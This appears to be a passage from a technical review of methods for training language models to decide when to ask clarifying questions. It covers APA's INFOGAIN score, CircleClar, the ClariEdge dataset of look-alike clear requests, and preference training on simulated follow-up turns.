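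In the second stage, the model rewrites each question in the second pile. The prompt tells it to add details such as a place or date if the question is ambiguous, and to repeat the question unchanged if it is clear. The method then compares how predictable the two versions are. For a question *x* of *N* tokens, the average entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}_x = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_{x,i}(v)\log p_{x,i}(v)$$

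where *p* with subscripts *x* and *i* is the probability the model gives to each possible token *v* at position *i*. The score is the drop in this average from the question to the model's own disambiguation:

$$\text{INFOGAIN} = \mathcal{H}_x - \mathcal{H}_{\hat{x}}$$

If the score exceeds 0.1, APA treats the question as ambiguous for this model, whatever AmbigQA's annotators decided. The idea is that only a model with relevant knowledge can add details that make it more certain.

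The third stage supplies the target reply. The fixed version of APA picks one of three stock requests, such as "Your question is ambiguous. Can you clarify your question?" In the generated version, the model compares the question with its disambiguation and asks about the difference. For "How many pages in a brave new world?", the model added that the user meant the 1932 edition, then asked which edition the user was interested in. The clarifying question doesn't always match the added detail. The model once added "in the usa" to a question about where *The Old Man and the Sea* was published, but then asked what book the title referred to.

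The fourth stage is ordinary SFT on equal numbers of "ask" examples and clear questions from the first pile. Llama 2 7B had 3,088 examples, 1,544 of each kind. If there are too many "ask" examples, APA keeps those with the highest INFOGAIN. This limit probably mattered more than the threshold for Llama 2 7B, because raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 left the number of examples unchanged. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

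### What APA achieved in 2024

Kim and colleagues tested the trained models on questions from outside AmbigQA. Two of the test sets, SituatedQA-Geo and SituatedQA-Temp, contain questions whose answers depend on a place or a time. The researchers made three more by having GPT-4o rewrite clear trivia questions to make them ambiguous. In AmbigTriviaQA, for example, "Where in England was actor Nigel Hawthorne born?" became "Where in the UK was the actor born?" GPT-4o and then people checked the rewritten questions.

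The table shows Llama 2 7B's F1 for asking, on a scale from 0 to 100. The APA figures are for the version with generated questions. The last row gives the score a model would get if it always asked, calculated from the number of ambiguous questions in each set.

| Training data | Examples | AmbigTriviaQA | SituatedQA-Geo | SituatedQA-Temp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of AmbigQA, human labels | 10,036 | 71.3 | 41.5 | 36.9 |
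| Random balanced subset, human labels | 3,088 | 71.0 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| Ambiguous questions with the most uncertain answers | 3,088 | 75.0 | 40.8 | 34.6 |
| APA | 3,088 | 75.7 | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| None, always ask | 0 | 66.7 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

APA did better than training on all the human labels while using less than a third as many examples. But on AmbigTriviaQA, a simpler method achieved most of the same gain by choosing the labeled ambiguous questions for which the model's answers had the highest entropy. APA's lead of 0.7 points over that method is smaller than the variation between training runs. Its lead is more convincing on SituatedQA, although on the time questions APA beats always asking for clarification by only about three points.

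The researchers suggest that the generated version usually scored lower than the fixed one because writing a specific question is harder to learn. They score responses only by checking for words such as "ambiguous", "unclear" or "not sure", so a model that says it isn't sure of the answer to an ambiguous question would get credit for asking about the ambiguity.

In an ablation, the researchers tested the choice of "ask" examples by keeping the clear half of the training data the same and changing only how they picked the other half.

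| Source of the "ask" examples | AmbigTriviaQA | SituatedQA-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled ambiguous, lowest INFOGAIN | 70.3 | 35.0 |
| Labeled ambiguous, random | 72.1 | 39.3 |
| Labeled ambiguous, highest INFOGAIN | 74.0 | 41.0 |
| Highest INFOGAIN, whatever the human label (APA) | 75.7 | 43.1 |

These results are the best evidence for fitting labels to the model. Human annotators had called all the questions in the first row ambiguous, but those questions made the worst training examples, as one would expect if the model couldn't detect the ambiguity. Ignoring the human labels altogether worked best.

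APA had the lowest misaligned clarification rate of all the trained methods in every comparison. Kim and colleagues use this rate to measure how often a model asks for clarification on questions it could already answer. INFOGAIN may not be the reason for APA's result, because the methods also used different clear examples. All of APA's were questions the model already answered correctly, so training directly reinforced answering such questions without asking for clarification, whereas the two subset methods used randomly chosen clear questions.

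APA usually improved F1 on clear questions, but not always. On SituatedQA-Geo, Mistral 7B scored 38.4 and 39.6 with the two versions of APA, compared with 47.3 when the researchers chose examples by answer entropy. Llama 2 13B scored 31.3 and 34.0 with APA and 40.2 with answer entropy. The fixed version's 31.3 was barely better than the 30.4 the model scored without training.

Lee and colleagues later got a much lower result for APA on AmbigTriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, an F1 of 25.5 for detecting ambiguous questions. This isn't a direct replication, because their experiments center on a new benchmark that defines ambiguity differently, but it is a reason for caution about how well APA's results carry over to other set-ups.

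### Does INFOGAIN reward predictable wording?

Because INFOGAIN is calculated from the words of the question without using the answers, it takes little compute, but the score can also rise for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

Suppose the model disambiguates a question by adding *m* tokens to the end. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the original *N* tokens keep their old entropies. If the added tokens have average entropy *h*, then

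$$\text{INFOGAIN} = \frac{m}{N+m}\,(\mathcal{H}_x - h)$$

The score is positive whenever the added words are more predictable than the original ones, and for a given *h* it grows with the number of words added. For example, if a question has eight tokens with an average entropy of 3, and the model adds four with an average of 1, INFOGAIN is 0.67, more than six times APA's threshold. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the added words changed the answer.

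The *Brave New World* question shows how this might happen. AmbigQA labels it clear, but in one example the model added "1932 novel" and "by aldous huxley", and APA classified the question as ambiguous. The author's name is very easy to predict after the title. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that the model knew of films, songs or other editions with the same name, and the example fits both explanations.

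The prompt provides some protection, because a model that follows it will repeat a clear question unchanged, which gives a score of exactly zero. Added length alone also isn't enough for a high score. One clear question about the winner of an Indian reality show grew from 9 words to 20 when the model rewrote it, and APA still classified it as clear. So INFOGAIN probably combines a useful signal, whether the model adds details, with a less useful one, how predictable those details are.

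Researchers could help separate the two with a simple control, adding true but irrelevant details to clear questions, such as the author of a famous novel, and checking how often INFOGAIN passes the threshold. Kim and colleagues don't report such a test. Cole and colleagues had raised a related problem a year earlier, warning that longer interpretations make an answer's likelihood harder to use as a measure of confidence.

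Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, tested INFOGAIN as a detector on three newer models. Half of the test questions were ambiguous, and half were clear rewrites of ambiguous questions. INFOGAIN classified 54% to 60% correctly on AmbigQA and 56% to 62% on SituatedQA, where guessing would get 50%. They used a threshold of 0.5 rather than APA's 0.1, which may have lowered its accuracy. The score can also be unreliable for other questions without hurting APA much, as long as the questions with the very highest scores are good training examples.

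### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

In October 2026, *What Is a Clarification?* defined perceived ambiguity more precisely by distinguishing world ambiguity from model ambiguity. World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a question permits, and model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can produce. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has a world ambiguity of at least two, because the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Its model ambiguity is one for a model that knows only the newer film.

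The paper estimates model ambiguity with a method called CircleClar, which checks whether the model can get from an answer to a clarified question and back again:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the original question. It does this six times, and the method pools the lists.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question to which that answer would be the only correct one. It may not put the answer in the question.
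3. The model answers each clarified question ten times. The method keeps the original answer if it comes back more often than any other and in at least six of the ten tries.

Suppose the model also lists Phil Harris, who voiced the bear in the 1967 film. It would have to write a question about the snake that has Phil Harris as its answer. But the answer to a question about the snake in the 1967 film should be Sterling Holloway, so Phil Harris is removed from the list.

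The model should say it doesn't know if no answers are left, answer if one is left, and ask for clarification if there are two or more.

The researchers tested CircleClar on factual questions and database queries with four models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It recovered the models' sets of correct answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve comparisons. It helps mainly by removing wrong answers, which benefits smaller models most. On a carefully checked set of 100 questions, 81% of the answers it kept for GPT-5.5 were correct, and it found 68% of the answers it should have found. A version of Hou and colleagues' method did better overall, with 79% correct and 85% found.

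CircleClar was also the best overall at detecting which questions were ambiguous for a given model. Most of the other methods, including a variant of INFOGAIN, did little better than chance. The comparison somewhat favors CircleClar, because the researchers created the correct labels with a similar test. They gave the model a human-written clarification and checked whether it reliably answered correctly.

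The cycle can miss mistakes when the model has learned something false, because the model may reach the same wrong answer every time. The cycle also misses interpretations that the model doesn't list on its own but would recognize if someone mentioned them.

While preparing the 100 checked questions, the researchers found that many of AmbigQA's labels and interpretations were wrong or incomplete. For example, AmbigQA labels "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous because it lists the time and the place as separate interpretations. APA may have beaten the human labels partly by dropping bad labels like this one, not only by matching what the model knew. Kim and colleagues' ablation can't separate these explanations.

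### When the model doesn't know what the user meant

Suppose a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, meaning the 1967 film, and the model knows the answer only for the 2016 film. Under CircleClar's rule, the model answers "Scarlett Johansson". *What Is a Clarification?* defends this on the grounds that the model has no other interpretation it can act on. But the user gets a wrong answer with no sign that the question had another meaning.

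Whether the rule is right depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either film, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*w*. Answering immediately scores 0.5 − 0.5*w* on average. Asking first subtracts *c* from the score, but the model can then answer if the user means the 2016 film and say "I don't know" if they mean the 1967 one. This scores 0.5 − *c* on average, so asking is better when *c* is less than 0.5*w*. The rule is correct if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer (*w* = 0), but few users would accept that assumption for a question about a drug or a contract.

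Asking is worth even more if the model can search the web, because it can look up the actor once the user has specified the film. If the search always succeeds, asking first is worth 1 − *c*, and the model should ask whenever *c* is below 0.5 + 0.5*w*. A label based only on the model's memory would still mark the request as one to answer without asking.

The model can only ask which film the user means if it knows that there are two. If it has never encountered the older one, measuring its uncertainty probably won't reveal the ambiguity. APA would then probably leave the question out of the training data, and the model would keep guessing. This probably affects people who mean something obscure the most, since a model is more likely to know the famous interpretation. APA's test sets count these missed questions as errors, and APA still generally scored higher than training on human labels.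 But the results don't show how it did on the questions where the model didn't know one of the interpretations.

Larger models can produce more of the alternatives, though even GPT-5.5 produced fewer correct answers per question, on average, than AmbigQA's annotators had listed. This difference between models also means that fitted labels go out of date. Lee and colleagues object that the labels change with the choice of model and with every update. A question labeled clear for Llama 2 may be ambiguous for its successor, so researchers would have to repeat the labeling for each new model.

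The problem is smaller for requests that lack a detail only the user can supply. A model can detect that "Book me a flight to Lisbon" has no date without any information about the user's plans. For such requests, a label based on the missing detail is likely to suit almost any model that can identify what the task requires.

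## Clear requests in the training data, and those that only look ambiguous

If every training example ends in a clarifying question, the model can lower its loss by asking every time. Needless questions can annoy people and pull the conversation off topic. When Kuhn and colleagues made a model ask for clarification of every clear question, this drift sometimes made its answers worse.

Researchers mix clear requests into the training data, with direct answers as targets. They have to decide how many to include, which mostly affects how readily the model asks for clarification. They also have to decide how closely the clear requests should resemble the ambiguous ones, which affects which cues the model must use to tell them apart.

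### How many to include

Ambiguous requests make up 80% of the training tasks in IN3, half of APA's examples and 28% of ClariEdge, a dataset from IBM Research. A deployed assistant may receive a much smaller share of ambiguous requests, in which case it will overestimate ambiguity by a predictable amount.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the correction for classifiers in general. Let *b* be the share of ambiguous requests in training and *b′* the share in use. If the trained model gives a request probability *p* of being ambiguous, the right probability in use, *p′*, satisfies

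$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

For example, suppose half the training examples were ambiguous, and the model's estimate *p* that a particular request is ambiguous is 0.5. If only 5% of real requests are ambiguous, the correct probability is 0.05. A model that asks whenever *p* is above 0.5 will ask about many requests that are almost certainly clear.

That can still be the right policy if failing to ask a necessary question does much more harm than asking a needless one. If it does four times as much harm, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of ambiguity is above 0.2. Elkan proved that a learner that acts at a threshold of 0.5 can be made to act at any other threshold *t* by multiplying the number of clear examples by *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 0.25 when *t* is 0.2. If one real request in ten is ambiguous, a representative training set has nine clear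 requests for each ambiguous one, and multiplying by 0.25 reduces the nine to 2.25.

ClariEdge has 2.6 clear requests for each ambiguous one. By the same arithmetic, this ratio suits an assistant for which one request in ten is ambiguous and failing to ask a needed question is about 3.4 times as bad as asking a needless one. If only 2% of requests are ambiguous, failing to ask would have to be about 19 times as bad for the ratio to be suitable.

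Elkan preferred to leave the training data alone and apply the threshold to the classifier's probabilities, because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods he examined. The balance of the training data does seem to affect fine-tuned language models, at least on a related task. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Speaking was right at about 13% of the test moments. The average of the F1 scores for speaking and for silence fell from 0.455 when "speak" examples made up 13% of the training data to 0.372 at 38% and 0.357 at 50%.

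However, the model hadn't become worse at distinguishing moments to speak from moments to stay silent. It ranked a random moment to speak above a random moment to stay silent 64% of the time before training and 66% after training on the half-and-half mix. The additional "speak" examples apparently just made it speak more readily. The evidence is thin, since the 66% has a confidence interval from 58% to 74% and Mendi and Bent didn't measure ranking for the other two mixes. Even the 13% mix did worse than the untrained model's 0.536, so the mix can't explain the whole decline.

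More data of the same kind may not help much. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a model trained on a tenth of the data chose correctly between asking and answering 94.2% of the time, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on half of it.

How impressive a score is also depends on the mix of vague and clear instructions in the test set. The agent in *CLEAT* asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3 and made the right choice on 83.95% of all instructions, the best result among the methods compared. Always asking would score higher, at 88%, because most of IN3's test tasks are vague. The agent's results on clear tasks are a better measure of its judgment than the overall score. The two reported percentages are consistent with three runs over the 108 tasks, in which case the agent correctly refrained from asking in 28 of 39 attempts at clear tasks, or 72%.

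### Which ones to include

Elkan's rule assumes that adding or removing clear examples doesn't change the kind of clear examples in the data. In practice the kind matters a lot, because the model learns whatever separates the two labels most easily. If the ambiguous examples are like "What are the park's opening hours?" and the clear ones are like "What is the capital of France?", the model can do well by looking for "the" plus a general noun, without checking whether the conversation has already named a park.

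When ambiguous requests are made by editing clear ones, using the originals as the clear examples makes the two sets more alike. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) creates the ambiguous questions in ClearVQA, a dataset of questions about images, by removing key information from clear questions, but it uses different questions as its clear examples. Using the originals would also have left a cue to which questions are ambiguous, since the originals tend to be longer.

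*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) addresses the length cue. It starts with 266 image questions whose answers depend on a fact the image doesn't show, such as "Is this behavior legal?" Adding "in Germany" makes that question clear, but adding "while wearing a blue jacket" makes it longer and leaves it just as ambiguous. A model trained on both has to learn whether the added phrase supplies the missing fact. The final dataset has 532 items, half of them ambiguous, so that a model can't do well by always asking for clarification or never asking.

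This was hard to learn. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to choose between asking and answering. The largest improved from 60% to 70% correct, but the other two reached only 50% and 54%, and guessing gets 50%. On ClearVQA, which none of them had trained on, the best result was 53%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models learned general patterns for when to ask, but a score so close to chance is weak evidence for that. With only about 370 training items, the models may not have had enough to learn from. Closer matching removes the easy solution, but a small model may not find the harder one.

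### ClariEdge's look-alikes came from a generator's mistakes

*A Small Model Asks Better*, by Lihong He, Lucian Popa and Marina Danilevsky, describes ClariEdge, the most direct test of including clear requests that only look ambiguous in the training data. ClariEdge is for assistants that search a collection of documents before they answer. The model can check a request twice, first using only the conversation and then also using the retrieved passages. Each time, it outputs either "CLEAR" or a clarifying question. The conversations cover Wikipedia, finance, government and technical documentation.

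The researchers tried to generate ambiguous questions by giving the language model Mistral-Large-3 existing conversations that mentioned several things of one type, and telling it to add a final question that could refer to more than one of them. They used a basic prompt for 793 conversations. For another 228, which were longer, they used a prompt that told the model to reason step by step, check its question and revise it.

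Many of the questions meant to be ambiguous were clear. "What are their capabilities?" came straight after an explanation of bots, so "their" could only mean the bots. Other questions asked about all the options at once, such as "Which one has the best battery life?" or just "Price?" An example of a question that was ambiguous is "Did he have a significant impact on the movement?", which followed a conversation about the Dadaists, so "he" could mean any of several artists.

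The researchers read every generated question and sorted it by hand, labeling the ambiguous ones "ask" and using the others as look-alikes. The test set has 58 ambiguous questions from this process and 79 look-alikes, so unless the researchers discarded many of the ambiguous ones, the generator failed to produce an ambiguous question more often than it succeeded. Labeling every question "ask" without reading it would then have made more than half of those labels wrong, compared with 14% or more in *LHAW*'s deletions.

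Annotators wrote the remaining ambiguous questions by hand, all with retrieved passages. The easy clear requests are a random sample from existing conversations.

| Kind | Training | Test | Final question | What the model also sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 967 | 104 | "How did the fast food chain establish a significant presence in the US?" | Passages about several chains |
| Random clear | 1,800 | 200 | "What is the capital of France?" | A passage with the answer |
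| Look-alike | 742 | 79 | "When are the services of this division available?" | An earlier message in which the user mentions working in the Northeast division |

### How a small tuned model compares with large prompted ones

The researchers fine-tuned small models on these 3,509 examples with LoRA and compared them with larger models that received written instructions but no training. The table shows the percentage of correct choices between "CLEAR" and a question. The last row is for a system that never asks.

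| Model | Ambiguous | Random clear | Look-alike | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol asks for clarification too often. It catches slightly more of the ambiguous questions than the tuned model, but it also asks for clarification on half of the clear requests that only look ambiguous and more than a quarter of the random clear requests. Only half of its clarifying questions are needed, compared with 96% of the tuned model's. GPT-4o asks too rarely, especially when it has passages to read. When those passages show several possible meanings, it asks only a third of the time.

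The overall score doesn't show most of this, because 73% of the test items are clear. On that score, GPT-5.6 Sol barely beats a system that never asks, and GPT-4o beats GPT-5.6 Sol because it asks less often. GPT-5.6 Sol does better on the F1 for asking, with 0.65 to GPT-4o's 0.56. The tuned model scores 0.94.

The untrained Granite model shows why the training data includes look-alikes, the clear requests that only look ambiguous. When requests came without passages, it asked for clarification on 44% of the look-alikes and only 34% of the truly ambiguous questions, so its questions were a worse guide to ambiguity than chance. After training, it asked for clarification on 4% of the look-alikes and 84% of the ambiguous questions.

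The comparison isn't entirely fair to the large models. The tuned model was trained on thousands of labels that reflect the researchers' view of which requests need a clarifying question, whereas the prompted models had only a page of rules and no worked examples. The tuned model's apparently better judgment could partly be familiarity with the researchers' labeling convention.

The labels are least certain for the look-alikes, where the result is most interesting. Two authors independently labeled 80 test items and disagreed on four, all of them among the 20 look-alikes in the sample. Because the labels are yes-or-no, one of the two must have disagreed with the official label each time, so on average they matched at most 90% of the official labels for these look-alikes. The tuned model matched 96%. A sample of 20 is too small to make much of the gap, but a model that agrees with the labels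 more often than careful readers do may have learned to detect something other than ambiguity.

### Training without the look-alikes

To measure what the look-alikes contribute, the researchers trained another small model, Granite-4.0-micro, with and without them.

| Training data | Ambiguous | Random clear | Look-alike | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Without look-alikes | 97.1 | 97.5 | 35.4 | 84.6 |

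Without look-alikes in training, the model asked for clarification on 51 of the 79 look-alikes in the test set, up from 10. A test set with only random clear requests would not have shown this increase. On such a test, the model trained without look-alikes would even seem better, since it recognizes more ambiguous questions and scores only one percentage point lower on the clear ones.

The comparison is confounded because the researchers removed 742 look-alikes without replacing them. This raised the share of "ask" examples from 28% to 35%, which alone should make the model ask more. As a rough estimate, Elkan's correction multiplies the odds of asking by 1.4, which should change the decision only for requests to which the first model gave a 41% to 50% chance of being ambiguous. The second model asked about 41 more look-alikes, and it seems unlikely that so many fell in that narrow band.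 It also asked about random clear requests at nearly the same rate as the first. So the kind of clear example probably matters much more here than the number, although a fine-tuned language model needn't follow Elkan's formula closely. Replacing the 742 look-alikes with 742 more random clear requests would have been a cleaner test.

Training on the look-alikes also made the model miss more of the clarifying questions it should have asked, 16 instead of 3. All 16 misses were on requests without passages, where the same generator produced both the ambiguous requests and the look-alikes. Among these, the training cut how often the model asked for clarification from at least 95% to 72% on ambiguous requests, and from 65% to 13% on look-alikes. The model learned to separate the two, but it also became less likely to ask about anything that looked ambiguous.

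On this test set, training on the look-alikes prevented 43 needless questions but caused 13 missed ones. The model trained without them is therefore the better choice for applications where a missed question does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a needless one. The trade-off partly reflects the model's limits, since Granite-4.1-3B made fewer mistakes of both kinds than Granite-4.0-micro when tuned on the same data.

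The paper also reports that look-alikes improved the questions. The researchers scored each question on whether it listed the right options, and the F1 was 89.5% with look-alikes in training and 84.9% without. But they scored questions only for the ambiguous requests that each model caught, which numbered 88 with look-alikes and 101 without. The additional 13 may well have been harder to write a good question for, so the comparison is weak evidence that look-alikes helped.

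### The perfect score on requests with passages

With retrieved passages, the tuned Granite-4.1-3B made no mistakes on 196 test items. Granite-4.0-micro got 99% right, and the best prompted model got 82%. This part of the test has no clear questions that look ambiguous, so the near-perfect scores show only that the models can tell ambiguous questions from ordinary clear ones.

Even that may be easier than it appears, because of how the researchers made the ambiguous questions. They gave annotators a type of thing, such as parks, and a list of examples. The annotators then wrote a question about "the park" without naming one, and a program added it to the end of an existing conversation. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) had used the same method for a benchmark. About three-quarters of the questions were on the same topic as the conversation or a similar one, and the rest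 changed the subject. The clear requests are in the conversations where they originally appeared.

A model might learn to ask for clarification when the last message doesn't quite follow from the earlier ones. It could also rely on how varied the retrieved passages are. For the ambiguous questions, the researchers deliberately widened the search to bring in more possible meanings, which could make the passages more varied regardless of whether the conversation settles the question. This doesn't prove that the model used these cues, but it could have scored 100% with them.

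Reviewers discarded the missing look-alikes when they removed attached questions that the earlier conversation had accidentally made clear, as Rosenthal and colleagues had also done. For instance, a question about "the park" might be attached to a conversation about one particular park. If the passages covered several parks, the question would look ambiguous, but the conversation would make it clear. Attaching clear questions to other conversations would also keep a sudden change of subject from revealing which questions are ambiguous.

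The scores without passages are better evidence, since the ambiguous questions and look-alikes there come from the same generator and both end an existing conversation. But a model could still use the wording to tell them apart. The researchers describe recurring patterns among the look-alikes, such as comparisons starting with "Which one" and single words like "Price?", and a model could learn these one by one. To rule that out, the same final question would have to appear after two different conversations. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has mentioned one division and ambiguous if the user has mentioned two, so the model would have to use the conversation to tell which it is.

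### Banking and telecoms

The researchers also tested Granite-4.0-micro on banking and telecoms, two subjects that weren't in the training data. They took clear requests about these subjects from *MTRAG-UN* and used the ClariEdge process to make new ambiguous questions and ones that only look ambiguous.

| Subject and model | Ambiguous | Random clear | Look-alike | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
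| Banking, fine-tuned Granite-4.0-micro | 87.3 | 97.5 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Banking, prompted GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1 | 67.1 | 29.2 | 61.7 |
| Telecoms, fine-tuned Granite-4.0-micro | 82.5 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Telecoms, prompted GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5 | 67.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 |

The tuned model did about as well on the new subjects as on the original ones, so it hadn't just memorized which parks or credit cards tend to need a question. GPT-5.6 Sol asked unnecessary questions even more often than before. The tuned model had a smaller advantage in the content of its questions. On banking, GPT-4o's questions listed the right options more reliably, with an F1 of 90% against 82%, although GPT-4o recognized only 42 of the 79 ambiguous requests and the tuned model recognized 69.

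These results show that the skill carries over to new subjects, and *A Small Model Asks Better* takes them as a sign that it is general. But the new questions came from the same process as the training data, so any cue that process leaves in the wording or the passages would carry over too.

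## Learning from pairs of better and worse replies

When SFT raises the probability of "Which astronaut do you mean?", it lowers the probability of every other reply, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The guess "20 July 1969" becomes less likely, but so does "Do you mean Armstrong or Bean?", an equally good question. A preference pair marks only the guess as worse, so it doesn't directly penalize other good questions.

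Training on pairs of replies teaches a model to ask for clarification only if the clarifying question is marked as the better reply, and the usual way of collecting preferences makes that unlikely.

### Why one-turn judgments favor guessing

Annotators usually rank several possible next replies to a conversation without seeing what would follow each one. Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants guess. A clarifying question only pays off a turn later, after the annotator has ranked the replies. An annotator who meant Armstrong therefore compares a finished, correct answer with a reply that asks for more work. Majority voting makes this worse. If 60% of annotators meant Armstrong, "20 July 1969" wins the vote, and the resulting data doesn't show that the other 40% meant something else.

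The evidence for this is indirect. Questions were less common in UltraFeedback's preferred replies, but those preferences are synthetic. Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama 7B models trained on human feedback. After DPO, the models used follow-up questions, acknowledgments and clarifications 12% less often on average, and their agreement with people about where to use them fell by 42%. These averages don't separate clarification from the other two behaviors.

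Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) show the effect in one case in *CollabLLM*. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lowercase and drops common words, neither of which the user requested. The other asks which options the user wants. A model that rated the helpfulness of each reply in isolation gave the code the higher score. When the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the whole conversation, the question scored clearly higher, because the first reply's guess had led to a wrong program.

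### Choosing the winner after the user replies

Zhang, Knox and Choi therefore label a pair only after the conversation has continued. Their method works on factual questions with one or more known answers, and treats each known answer as a different user:

1. A model trained to clarify writes six candidate questions, and a model trained to answer gives one direct answer.
2. For each candidate question, a simulated user who expects a particular answer writes a reply. This happens once for every expected answer.
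3. An answering model reads each conversation and gives a final answer.
4. Each candidate question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share of users whose expected answer it matches.
5. The higher-scoring reply in a pair is the better one. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three users ask "When did he land on the moon?" One means Neil Armstrong, another Alan Bean, and the third Alan Shepard, who landed on 5 February 1971.

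| First reply | Armstrong user | Bean user | Shepard user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20 July 1969" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "Which astronaut do you mean?" | Right | Right | Right | 3/3 |
| "Do you mean the first man on the moon?" | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| "Do you want the date or the time of day?" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |

In the third row, the Bean and Shepard users both say no, and the model guesses Bean for both. In the last row, everyone wants the date, so the model learns nothing from the replies and guesses Armstrong three times. The question in that row ties with the direct answer, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

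The scores also depend on which facts the answering model can give correctly. If it could give only Armstrong's date, "Which astronaut do you mean?" would also score 1/3, and the direct answer would be the preferred reply in that pair too. So the method labels a question as worthwhile only if the model can use the user's reply, and nobody has to measure the model's uncertainty first.

The tie rule penalizes asking only very slightly. If a direct answer satisfies four users out of five and a question satisfies all five, the question still ranks higher, even though four of them had to answer a question they didn't need. Each expected answer also counts as one user, no matter how few people have it in mind. Both features encourage the model to ask more often than real users might like.

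### Small changes in the balance of pairs

How the ties go matters a great deal, because DPO can exaggerate the balance of its pairs. Take a group of requests that the model can't tell apart, and suppose the question is the better reply in a share *q* of their pairs. SFT with the same share of questions as targets would teach the model to ask with probability *q*. The DPO loss is instead smallest when

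$$s(\text{ask}) - s(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where *s* is the change in log-probability since the start of training. Zhang, Knox and Choi set β to 0.1. If *q* is 0.6, the right side is about 4.05, which multiplies the odds of asking by 58. A model that asked 10% of the time before training would then ask 87% of the time. If *q* is 0.4, it would ask about 0.2% of the time.

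Training normally stops well before this minimum, but the calculation shows how moving a fifth of the pairs from one side to the other could turn a model that mostly asks into one that almost never does. A small number of pairs may be enough to change a model's behaviour noticeably. The drift towards clarification and hedging in *It Depends* came from training on 1,368 preferred replies, only about a fifth of which were clarifications.

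### What the simulated outcomes taught

The training questions came from NQ-Open, a set of Google queries with answers from up to five annotators each. GPT-4 first wrote clarifying questions for 8,800 queries, to be used for supervised fine-tuning. It based the questions on AmbigQA's human answers for half of the queries and on answers sampled from Llama 2 for the other half. The preference stage used about 64,600 other queries. The test set was 1,960 AmbigQA questions. GPT-4 simulated the users in testing, replacing the smaller simulator used in training.

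The table shows Llama 2 7B's answer F1, a measure of how well the model's answers match those the users expected. When a model asks a clarifying question first, an answer counts only if it goes to the user who expected it. "Turns" is the average number of replies the model needs.

| Training | Turns | Clear | Ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer, SFT | 1 | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, SFT | 2 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
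| Always ask, DPO on one-turn preferences | 2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Always ask, DPO on simulated outcomes | 2 | 38.3 | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| Ask or answer, SFT | 1.12 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 |
| Ask or answer, DPO on simulated outcomes | 1.56 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 24.3 |

Simulated outcomes beat one-turn preferences by 4.5 points here, by 5.6 points with Llama 3 8B, and by 4.4 points with Gemma 7B. The one-turn preferences came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons, so they were not a weak baseline. The comparison is good evidence that looking ahead picks better questions. But both sets of pairs contained only clarifying questions, so it can't show whether one-turn preferences favor guessing.

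The gain on clear questions is suspicious. Always asking, with simulated outcomes, raised F1 by 12.9 points on clear questions and 11.4 on ambiguous ones, compared with always answering. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer even when the request is clear. Some of these questions may really be ambiguous, since AmbigQA's labels are unreliable. The gain may also come from the simulated user, which has access to the expected answer when it replies. The method discards replies that contain the answer, but a reply can still narrow down the possible answers in a way that a real person who doesn't know the answer could not.

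Training may even encourage this. Only about 10% of NQ-Open's training queries have more than one expected answer. Each of the others has a single simulated user, so a clarifying question can beat the direct answer only if the user's reply helps the model find an answer it would otherwise have missed.

The model that could choose between asking and answering answered 44% of questions directly. Its choices matched AmbigQA's labels 53.7% of the time and gave an F1 of 24.3, only slightly better than random choices with the same share of direct answers (52.1% and 23.4). It was better at answering immediately when a question was clear and its own answer was right, with 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices. The pairs seem to have taught it a little about which questions it could answer correctly, but almost nothing about which questions were ambiguous.

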